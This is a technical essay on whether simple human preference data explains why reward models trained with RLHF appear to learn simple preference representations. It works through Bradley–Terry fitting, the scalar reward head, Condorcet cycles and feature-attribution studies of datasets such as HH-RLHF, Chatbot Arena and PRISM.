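# Does simple human preference data produce simple preference representations in language models?

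## Preference pairs, reward models and four meanings of "low-dimensional"

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, gives the network fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but it does not make the network answer questions in the way people want. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this training relies on preference data, which records which of two responses to a prompt a person chose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic method, developers first use this data to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher scores.

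A network's learned representation of preference often looks simple. A few properties of a response, such as length, helpfulness, harmlessness and style, seem to account for most of its score. One explanation is that people's recorded choices depend mostly on a few properties, so a network has little else to learn from them. This explanation claims both that the data are low-dimensional, meaning that a few quantities describe most of the variation in them, and that this is why the network's representation is simple. Evidence for one claim is not by itself evidence for the other.

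### How a choice becomes a preference pair

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which one a person preferred. Developers collect pairs because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF.

The AI company Anthropic described an early and influential preference dataset, now known as HH-RLHF, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers wrote messages to a chat model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate red-teaming sessions, where the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

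The label omits much of what a worker thought. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally weighted binary choices, so training did not distinguish moderate from strong preferences among the remaining pairs. The researchers' own judgements later matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness and some from honest differences in taste, and a binary label cannot separate them. The label is also relative, since, as Lambert notes, the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

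Six datasets supply most of the evidence on the question, and their labels come from very different sources:

- HH-RLHF: crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork chose between two replies.
- Chatbot Arena: visitors to a public website write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models' answers, a design by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*.
- PRISM: 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries rated replies from 21 models on a slider, for Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.
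- Community Alignment: 3,603 paid annotators in five countries each picked the best of four responses, for Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.
- HelpSteer: about 200 US annotators scored single responses on five attributes, for Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*; its successor, by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used about 1,000.
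- UltraFeedback: the language model GPT-4, with no human raters, scored responses on four aspects, for Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*.

Preference datasets also differ in the options they give raters. Arena voters can declare a tie or mark both answers as bad, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, whereas HH-RLHF contains no ties. PRISM, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback use ratings on a scale, which become preference pairs only after someone matches a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one.

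### What a dataset can measure and what its labels express

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, break the making of a preference pair into three steps. Someone draws a prompt p, then two responses r_A and r_B to that prompt, and then a label y. The probability of the whole record is the product

Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p).

The middle term determines what they call measurable preferences, which concern properties that differ between the two responses, so a choice could reveal a preference about them. The last term determines expressed preferences, which concern the properties that predict which response people chose. A property has to be measurable before anyone can express a preference about it.

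Zhang and colleagues illustrate the point with a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that generates the candidate replies almost never writes the religious one, the dataset will contain no pair comparing the two, so collecting more labels won't show who prefers which.

This problem is common. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models on everyday prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the values in them. On average, only 15% of the sets contained even one response that leaned towards traditional rather than secular-rational values. The classifier matched the known labels on hand-curated responses only 80 to 91% of the time, but errors at that rate do not explain why traditional-leaning responses were so rare. In a survey, 15,000 people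 from the same five countries as Community Alignment chose among responses curated to differ in their values. Their choices, however, varied widely within every country.

Researchers sometimes make a preference hard to measure on purpose. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not confound people's choices. If length predicts little in PRISM, the word limit is enough to explain why, and the participants may still care about length as much as anyone else. More generally, a dataset can look low-dimensional because its responses differ in few ways, even if the people who labelled it care about many others.

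### From pairs to a score

Write r(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives to response y on prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs. The gradient from each pair is scaled by the probability that the model still gives to the rejected response, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.12 when the chosen response leads by two points. Pairs in which the chosen response already leads by a wide margin therefore change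 the network little.

The resulting probabilities can be quite accurate. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the probabilities computed from score differences matched the observed rate of agreement very well for models fitted only to helpfulness pairs. Models fitted to both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were slightly under-confident.

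The formula contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Wang and colleagues, in their work on HelpSteer2, point out that adding any quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 3 on one prompt and a score of 1 on another cannot be compared. The formula also has no term for the person who chose. Two annotators with opposite tastes contribute to one shared score, and the fit settles on a compromise. (Chiang and colleagues use the same formula in Chatbot Arena with one coefficient for each language model. Those coefficients rank models and carry no information about what in a response won the vote.)

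### Why a single reward direction is no discovery

Inside the network, each layer represents the text as a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. A standard reward model takes the hidden state φ(x, y) at the end of the response in the final layer and multiplies it by a learned vector w:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y).

This last step is the scalar head, and w is the reward direction. The difference between two responses' scores is w · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)), so any part of φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) at right angles to w does not affect it.

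A scalar head always reads out one direction because it only computes an inner product with one vector. This would be true even if people's preferences had three hundred components or someone shuffled all the labels before training, so finding "one reward direction" in such a model shows nothing about the data. Similarly, the HelpSteer2 reward models of Wang and colleagues read out at most five directions because they use a linear layer with five outputs, one for each attribute.

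Whether a reward direction represents something simple depends on how many distinct properties it combines. Suppose that a hidden state encodes correctness, brevity and politeness along three perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃, and that training produces the reward direction w = 3u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃. The score is then a weighted sum of the three properties, dominated by correctness. The weights depend in part on which properties vary in the training pairs. Another model could also have a single reward direction but spread its weight evenly over fifty properties, in which case it would not have learned something simple.

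In his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists what a reward model has to compress into a single number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used. Training normally adjusts the layers beneath the head as well as w, so the network can compute a complex judgement in those layers and represent only the result along w. Inspecting w alone would not show how complex the judgement was.

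### Four claims under one name

"Human preferences are low-dimensional" can mean at least four things:

- (a) A few features of responses predict people's pooled choices.
- (b) A few factors explain the ratings that people give on many attributes.
- (c) People differ from one another along a few dimensions.
- (d) A few hidden-state directions carry the preference that a network has learned.

Each claim counts something different, so each needs different evidence. For pooled choices, Movva and colleagues described each pair with about four active features from a list of 32. They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over seven datasets, these few features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. Here "a few" refers to the number of features active in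 a typical pair, and different pairs use different features.

In HelpSteer2's ratings, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so two of the five attributes are close to being one measurement. This may be because wrong answers seldom help. It may also be a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a response influences their scores on separate attributes. Neither explanation is about differences between people, which *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) studies. It concludes that a fairly small subset of preferences encodes much of the variation between individuals.

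The claim about hidden states needs evidence from inside a network. For example, it would support the claim if removing a few directions from the hidden state destroyed the network's ability to predict choices, while removing many others did no harm. This test succeeds trivially at the input to a scalar head, because removing w is enough. It is informative in earlier layers, or in a language model without such a head.

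In the following example, (a) holds but (c) fails. Suppose a thousand annotators all prefer the response that answers the question, but each also has personal tastes on fifty other properties, such as humour, formality or the use of examples. The tastes are as often positive as negative, and a taste on one property is unrelated to a taste on any other. Pooling all the choices cancels out the personal tastes, so the pooled data have one dimension, and the best guess about which response will win depends only on whether it answers the question. The differences between annotators still have fifty dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, would find some fifty directions that each account for roughly 2% of the variation, so no short list of directions could summarise how the annotators differ.

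Real data contain a milder version of this. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that annotators tended to dislike prose where a list was possible. On average, a standard increase in that feature lowered the log-odds of being chosen by 0.37. But the effect had a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, larger than the average effect, and an estimated 18% of annotators preferred prose. A pooled model that learns to favor lists would therefore be wrong about nearly a fifth of them. This shows that a pooled weight can hide disagreement, but prose against lists is a single axis, so it doesn't show how many such axes there are.

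Conversely, (c) can hold while (a) fails. This would happen if everyone shared a standard with dozens of components and differed only in how much they disliked long answers.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

Once the four claims are separated, the explanation runs from data to training to representation. In the data, a few properties of responses predict most pooled choices. Training strengthens whatever helps predict the labels, so the network learns to weigh those properties, and training does little to make it weigh others. A few hidden-state directions then encode the learned preference. Finding both simple data and a simple representation would not show that the first caused the second. Evidence for that has to come from changing the data while keeping the model and the measurement method fixed.

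Preference representations could also look simple for reasons other than simple preference data. The pretrained model may already arrange text along a few broad directions, such as from bad writing to good, and preference training may only reuse them. The reward model's scalar output also reduces everything the network has learned to one number, whatever the labels contain.

The third rival explanation is the measuring method. PCA ranks directions by how much variation they explain, so a researcher can always report a short list of top directions. Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a learned list. They set its sparsity in advance, to an average of four active features per pair. They report that larger settings gave more redundant features and hardly better predictions, which makes the choice of four less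 arbitrary. However, their autoencoder worked on vectors from a general-purpose text-embedding model. Its features describe how the responses in a dataset differ and which differences are associated with being chosen. They are not evidence about the hidden states of a network trained on those choices.

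## How training data limits what a reward model can learn

A reward model is simple enough to solve by hand if training adjusts only the reward direction w and leaves the hidden state φ fixed. Statisticians have studied such models since 1973, when Springall proposed Bradley–Terry scores that are linear combinations of features, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). The solution shows which properties of the data determine w.

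### Solving for the weights

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, write the training problem in terms of the difference z = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected). Training then maximises

E[log σ(w · z)] − λ|w|²,

where E averages over the preference pairs and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The quantity w · z is the pair's margin, the amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. For small margins, log σ(t) ≈ −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8. Write μ = E[z] for the average difference and Σ = E[zzᵀ] for the matrix of average products of differences. The objective becomes

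−log 2 + (w · μ)/2 − (wᵀΣw)/8 − λ|w|².

At the maximum the gradient is zero, so μ/2 − Σw/4 − 2λw = 0, which rearranges to

w ≈ 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ.

The vector μ records how much more of each feature the chosen responses have. Σ records how widely the features differ within pairs and which differences tend to occur together. (Luo and colleagues use a similar expansion to argue for a link between preference learning and PCA, but they first centre z, which sets μ to zero.)

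### Length and accuracy

Suppose that φ has two features, length and accuracy, each scaled so that the average squared difference within a pair is 1. Longer responses tend to be more accurate, and the product of the two differences averages 0.5. The variances of the differences are then close to 1, and their correlation is close to 0.5. Chosen responses are on average 0.4 units longer and 0.2 units more accurate than rejected ones, so μ = (0.4, 0.2).

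Without a penalty, the formula gives w = (0.8, 0). Accuracy gets no weight, even though chosen responses are more accurate on average, because their length advantage of 0.4 already predicts their entire accuracy advantage of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If chosen responses were only 0.1 units more accurate, accuracy would get a weight of about −0.27, and the model would give the more accurate of two equally long responses a lower score.

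The number of features that predict choices can therefore differ from the number that receive weight. In this example, both features predict choices but only one receives weight. With μ = (0.4, 0), only length predicts choices by itself, but both features receive weight, about (1.07, −0.53). The weight on accuracy is negative because, among equally long responses, the less accurate one tends to win. If only a few properties correlate with winning, it follows that only a few receive weight when the properties vary more or less independently, but not otherwise.

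With the same data, a penalty of λ = 0.125 changes the weights to about 0.37 for length and 0.11 for accuracy, which previously had zero weight. The penalty shrinks weight most in directions along which pairs differ least. Length and accuracy mostly rise together, and 60% of the weight in that direction remains. Only a third remains in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Without the penalty, the contributions from these two directions to accuracy's weight cancel exactly. The 0.11 appears because the penalty shrinks them unequally, so it is not evidence that people value accuracy for its own sake.

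Shrinking a reward model's weights with a penalty could make a learned preference look simple. In a hidden state with thousands of directions, a penalised model relies mainly on the directions in which the two responses in a training pair tend to differ widely. A property that people care about would contribute little to the score if it varied little within pairs.

### Where the approximation fails

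The formula is less accurate for larger margins. At a margin of 0.8, which is typical of the unpenalised example, the approximation to log σ is −0.373 and the exact value is −0.371. At a margin of 4, the approximation is −0.69 and the exact value is −0.02. The quadratic peaks at a margin of 2, so beyond that point a larger margin counts as a worse fit, although the real objective keeps improving.

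The formula fails completely if some w ranks every training pair correctly and there is no penalty. Scaling up that w always improves the fit, so there is no finite solution. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent then converges to the max-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. This direction depends on the hardest pairs, while μ and Σ are averages over all pairs. Convergence is very slow, but Bao (2026) shows in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* that the weights roughly align with the max-margin direction much earlier.

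A linear model is unlikely to rank every pair correctly when people disagree and pairs far outnumber features. Luo and colleagues, for example, had 550,000 pairs but hidden states of only a few thousand dimensions. A network whose lower layers are also trained can fit far more of the data.

### Properties that never differ within a pair

Suppose a third feature records whether a response cites its sources, and no response in the dataset does. The third entry of z is then zero in every pair, so the weight w₃ never affects a margin, and any value of w₃ fits the choices equally well. The same would be true if every response cited its sources.

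Some other part of the training procedure has to settle w₃. With a penalty, the third row of the equation reduces to 8λw₃ = 0, so the weight is zero. Without one, gradient descent leaves w₃ wherever it started, because the gradient from each pair is a multiple of z. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, state the general version: gradient descent on a linear model can only add combinations of the training vectors to the starting weights. If w₃ starts at 0.3, it stays there. The finished model then gives a response with citations a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal one, a preference that no annotator ever expressed. (The argument is for plain gradient descent. Gunasekar and colleagues show that some other optimisers, such as natural gradient descent, can leave this set of weights.)

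A similar problem arises when two features always differ by the same amount between the responses being compared. If every response that is one unit longer is also one unit more accurate, the choices determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. In general, the differences z must span the whole feature space to determine every weight. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves this for a Bradley–Terry model that combines several rewards, and gives a sufficient condition that amounts to Σ having an inverse. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives a related example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. Such data provide no basis for comparing the scores of poems with those of code.

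Pretraining can affect how a reward model scores properties that the preference data don't vary, though seldom through w itself, since developers often attach a new scalar head with small weights. It can have this effect through the features. Suppose pretraining has led the network to represent accuracy and citations along one shared direction, because careful writing tends to have both. If the preference data vary only accuracy and training puts a weight of 0.5 on the shared direction, citations also get a weight of 0.5. Pretraining can also matter in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. These methods start from the pretrained parameters, which already make some responses more probable than others. Experiments that vary the base model could test whether real models inherit preferences in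 these ways.

### What a single score cannot express

A scalar reward cannot represent some patterns of choice, however many features φ has. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this circular majority preference a Condorcet cycle.

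For the Bradley–Terry model to predict a two-thirds chance that A beats B, A's score must exceed B's by log 2, or about 0.69. B's score must exceed C's by the same amount, and C's must exceed A's. These three differences would add up to about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The equal scores would look simple, even though each annotator has a definite ranking.

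Scores can also fail to fit preferences that contain no cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each two-thirds of the time, the majority ranking is A, B, C. But to match the first two results, A must score log 2 above B, and B log 2 above C, which implies that A beats C 80% of the time. As *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains, preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive.

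Two numbers per response are enough to represent the cycle above. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) replaces the scalar score with a vector for each response and compares two vectors using a rule whose result changes sign when the responses are swapped. If A, B and C are placed at equal distances around a circle, this rule can make each one beat the next. So a reward model can fail on a low-dimensional pattern because its output has only one dimension.

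It is less clear how often cycles occur in real preference data. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that, with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The second result assumes that annotators' rankings follow a particular random model, so it does not estimate how common cycles are in practice. Real annotators agree on many comparisons, such as preferring a correct answer to gibberish. A dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt also cannot contain a cycle within a prompt.

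### Separating the two kinds of loss

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, combine the limits of φ and of the scalar score in one equation. Let p̄ be the true share of annotators' choices that favour one response over another. Let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all pairs that look identical through φ, and let q be the reward model's predicted probability. The excess loss is the model's loss minus that of an ideal predictor that knows p̄, and it splits exactly into

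E[KL(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ q)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much worse predictions get when they use the second probability instead of the first. The first term, the embedding loss, comes from distinctions that φ omits. The second, the agreement cost, comes from forcing the remaining preferences into one score per response. If φ gives every response the same features, p̃ is 50% everywhere and equal scores match it, so all the loss is embedding loss. If φ distinguishes every response, all the loss is agreement cost.

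In the three-way cycle, both extremes lead to the same 50% predictions and the same total loss, about 0.057 per pair of different responses. A finer φ only moves the loss from the first term to the second. More generally, Dong and colleagues prove that as φ becomes finer, the embedding error cannot increase and a lower bound on the frequency of visible cycles cannot decrease.

They conclude that a representation of intermediate size may be best. In their experiments, adding dimensions reduced the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They used synthetic data as well as real ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues.

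The decomposition is sound, but this conclusion needs a qualification. If a finer φ retains everything in a coarser one, a sufficiently flexible score head can ignore the extra detail and compute the same reward, so the lowest achievable loss on the full distribution cannot rise. If the total loss does rise after such a refinement, the reward must be restricted or imperfectly fit. The first term, the embedding loss, is more useful for judging simplicity, because a small value with a coarse φ would show that a few distinctions capture most of the information in pooled choices.

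### When training also changes the features

The derivation above holds φ fixed, but developers usually train the layers beneath the head too. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses the simplest case, a two-layer linear network with score v · Bs, where s is the input, B computes the features and v is the head. Training leaves B unchanged for input directions that never occur in the training data. But training also changes v, so the score can change even for inputs whose features stay the same. If a property never varies in the training data, the model may keep its pretrained representation while the property's effect on the score changes.

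Kumar and colleagues also tested image classifiers on ten datasets. Training all the layers instead of only the head raised average accuracy from 83% to 85% on familiar kinds of data but lowered it from 66% to 59% on unfamiliar kinds. These experiments did not test reward models, and theory does not settle how far φ moves when one is trained. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) predicts that features will change relatively little when a new head starts with small weights, but notes that full fine-tuning can rotate them into a different subspace. In simulations with small networks, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found that full fine-tuning distorted pretrained features from the start of training.

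Even when a few features predict nearly every choice, the hidden state need not be low-rank (confined to a few directions). If length decided every choice, a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions could still encode topic, language and accuracy, because pretraining put them there and directions at right angles to w have no effect on the preference loss. A penalty on the network's parameters might shrink the unused directions, but fitting the choices does not require removing them.

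A low-rank change in the hidden states is also weak evidence that the preference data are simple. In the linear network of Kumar and colleagues, the gradient for the feature matrix B is the head v multiplied by a combination of training inputs, so each step moves every hidden state along v, whatever the labels are.

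## Which features of responses predict human choices

Researchers need a list of properties before they can test which ones are associated with a response being preferred. The number that seem to matter depends a good deal on where that list comes from.

### Factors chosen in advance

*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) studied human judgements that OpenAI had collected on summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. It described each summary using a hand-written list of 37 factors. Some were simple measurements, such as the summary's length quartile or how much of the source text it covered. Others came from asking GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the summary was fluent, whether it served the same purpose as the original post, and whether each of its facts appeared in the post.

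They then treated the factors as players in a tournament. When one summary beats another, every factor that only the winner has counts as beating every factor that only the loser has. If a fluent summary with two invented facts beats a clumsy one with none, fluency records a win over having no invented facts, and so does having two of them. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model gives each factor i a strength p_i such that

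P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with p_i equal to e raised to the factor's score.

In 5,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, the strongest factor was serving the same purpose as the post, with a score of 0.074. Clarity, a matching style and fluency came next. Containing many invented facts came last, with a score of 0.007. Under the model, the strongest factor therefore has a 92% chance of beating the weakest.

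The most favoured factors varied by task. People preferred long news summaries that covered much of the article, but for Reddit posts, the very longest summaries ranked only eighth among the favoured factors. The least favoured factors varied less across tasks. People disliked summaries that were too short, invented facts or strayed from the main point, though straying made little difference for news because the news summaries rarely did it.

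Hu and colleagues acknowledge that counting every factor of the winner as beating every factor of the loser is a strong assumption. For example, short summaries tend to cover little of the source, so if people objected only to the missing content, shortness would still be counted as losing. As a check, the researchers added meaningless random factors, and none ranked among the strongest or weakest. But this check can't detect a factor that has no effect itself and regularly accompanies one that does. A ranking also doesn't show how many choices the factors would predict together, and so how many factors are enough.

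### Reasons supplied by a language model

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* used GPT-4o to produce its list of features. The researchers started with 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single turn and did not end in a tie. For each conversation, they showed GPT-4o the question, both responses and the user's vote, and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons for the vote. GPT-4o gave 4,469 different reasons, then grouped them into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the conversations. Clarity appeared in 48% of conversations, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

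According to the methods section, these 21 categories represent more than 89% of the 4,469 generated reasons. The abstract instead describes this percentage as the share of "preference variation across individuals" that the categories capture, and a figure caption describes it as coverage of the original dataset. The percentage does not measure variance in choices, which would require predicting votes from the categories, or variation across individuals, which would require comparing voters with one another.

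Coverage could be high even if the votes were pure noise. If every vote were replaced with a coin flip, GPT-4o would still be given a "winning" response and could still describe it as clearer or more thorough. The 21 categories might cover as many of the reasons as before, although nothing could predict the votes. The categories are also very broad. "Clarity" contains 474 of the original reasons, including "situational awareness" and "visual or spatial imagery".

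To check the reasons with people, the researchers recruited 50 raters online and showed each of them 20 pairs, along with which response had won. Raters could select any of six options to explain the result: the reason GPT-4o had generated for that pair, four reasons taken from elsewhere in the dataset, and "other reason(s)". They selected the generated reason about 70% of the time, much more often than a randomly drawn one, and "other" only 8.35% of the time. The researchers infer that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences.

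That inference is too strong because the raters were explaining a stranger's vote, they could tick several boxes, and GPT-4o had written one of the options specifically for that pair. Their answers are good evidence that the generated reasons are plausible and specific to the pair. But a reason can sound plausible to someone who knows the result even if the voter didn't have it in mind and it doesn't help predict the vote.

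A training experiment supports some of the categories more firmly. The researchers used DPO to train two language models on subsets of the votes, one category at a time. Training on the votes that GPT-4o had attributed to conciseness made responses 60% shorter, so this category reflects a real pattern in the data. But training produced a significant improvement for only about 40% of the categories. The researchers suspect that some subsets were too small and that their training method suits style better than accuracy.

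### Features learned from the responses

Movva and colleagues build their list from the responses alone, before looking at any votes. A text-embedding model first turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting response B's vector from response A's describes how the two differ. The sparse autoencoder then expresses each difference as values for its 32 features. A positive value means A has more of the property, a negative value means B does, and zero means the pair does not differ in it.

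At this stage each feature is only a column of numbers. To describe a feature, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs in which it takes a large value and ask what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model then applies the proposed description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values. In the five datasets they analyse most closely, 22 to 31 of the 32 features pass.

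The votes enter only at the last step, a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ).

Here z_j is the value of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α allows for a general tendency to prefer A. β_j therefore measures how strongly feature j is associated with winning among pairs with the same difference in length. On Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31.

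Each of these regressions contains only one feature and length, so overlapping features can each appear to matter. In PRISM, for example, the list includes not mentioning being an AI (+8 points), not describing oneself as a conversational assistant (+5) and avoiding the phrase "As an AI" (+5). These are nearly the same property, so counting features can overstate how many distinct things people responded to.

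The coefficients are also associations, so they don't show why people chose one response over another. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Judging by the examples, people were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. The losing responses advised a user who wanted ideas for formal clothes to rent an outfit, and a user who wanted help building a first website to choose a web host that runs on renewable energy. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to questions about the environment.

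### How much the features predict

To test how well the features predict human choices, Movva and colleagues fitted a regression on all of them together. Averaged over seven datasets, the regression achieved an AUC of 0.672, while a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter language model achieved 0.766. Guessing would give 0.5, so the regression's improvement over guessing (0.172) was about 65% of the reward model's (0.266). Movva and colleagues report 67%, and may have averaged the percentages for the individual datasets.

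Most of the shortfall arises before the autoencoder is applied. A linear classifier that used all 1,536 numbers in the embedding differences achieved 77% of the reward model's improvement. By the paper's estimate, the sparse features retained 84% of what the embeddings could predict, so reducing a long vector to about four active features lost relatively little predictive information. This is good evidence that a few active features can describe the part of the embedding that predicts pooled choices. However, the reward model also learned much that a linear classifier could not extract from the embeddings, and the experiment does not estimate how many features that part would need.

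Results also varied widely around the average from dataset to dataset. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on Chatbot Arena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The low figure for HH-RLHF is surprising because its crowdworkers had two named goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. Giving annotators few instructions does not guarantee that a few concrete features will predict their choices. What makes a response helpful may be very different in a conversation about a broken tap than in one about a difficult relative.

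All of these percentages are shares of what a reward model can predict. An AUC of 0.766 leaves many choices unexplained, and these could reflect carelessness, personal taste or properties that the reward model failed to learn. On Community Alignment, a larger reward model with 8 billion parameters predicted only slightly more of the held-out choices than the smaller one (68.7% against 68.6%).

The figures also exclude prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, which Movva and colleagues removed, although they kept ambiguous cases. (In an appendix, they describe the filter as removing rows marked "subjective", which looks like a slip.) Two solutions to an equation can have nearly identical wording while only one is right. Their embeddings would then differ only slightly, and no short list of stylistic features would identify the winner. With such questions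 included, the share that a few features explain might well have been lower.

The researchers also checked the features against notes that some Community Alignment annotators had written to explain their choices. The method had not used these notes. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the note mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match for 60% of the notes, compared with 33% when the researchers substituted four inactive features. This is stronger evidence than asking strangers to endorse a suggested reason, because the annotators were explaining their own choices. The other 40% of notes don't show how many reasons the features missed, because some were vague and people are often poor at describing why they chose something.

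### The same feature can have opposite effects

In HH-RLHF, responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing were 14 points less likely to win. On Chatbot Arena, refusal had the largest effect of any feature, and it made responses less likely to win. In the Arena pairs where this feature was most active, one response was typically an appropriate refusal and the other contained unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one.

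These two features are not identical, because Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset. To compare the datasets on the same features, they wrote one set of descriptions and had a language model apply it to 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Preferences in Reddit and Chatbot Arena were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured an informal tone, which was the most disliked of the compared features in PRISM. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences, while Community Alignment annotators disfavoured them.

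Direct, on-topic answers tended to win across the datasets, and structured formatting tended to beat plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, a direct answer with concrete suggestions raised the win rate by 36 points, and writing prose instead of a list lowered it by 48. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset.

A short list of predictive features for each dataset therefore does not add up to a short list for human preferences in general. This matters because developers commonly train on mixtures of datasets. Suppose a mixture draws equally from two sources, and jokes raise a response's log-odds of winning by 0.4 in one and lower them by 0.4 in the other. A model given only the responses would assign jokes a weight near zero, which would look like indifference. A reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it could learn that jokes suit some questions and not others. That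 would fit the data better, but the learned preference would be more complicated than the one in either source.

Within a single dataset, the prompt seems to matter less. When Movva and colleagues embedded each response together with its prompt, the linear classifier predicted votes no better than it did from the response alone. They suggest that responses often reveal the relevant parts of the prompt. For example, an answer might begin by restating the user's budget for a trip.

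### How the choice of responses shapes the list

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, yet the autoencoders found very different features in them. In PRISM, the features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages at all. Giving an informative answer of several sentences instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement had the largest effect, raising the win rate by 44 points. In Community Alignment, most features concern content, such as whether a response recommends luxury or economy, respects tradition and authority, proposes a technological solution, or talks about community.

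This contrast must come from the prompts or the responses, because the autoencoder does not use the annotators' votes. Movva and colleagues think the likely cause is how each project generated its responses. PRISM sampled each response independently from a pool of language models, some of which refused prompts that others answered. Community Alignment prompted one model to write four responses that expressed diverse values. A model writing four responses at once tends to keep its style constant, so the responses differ in what they recommend.

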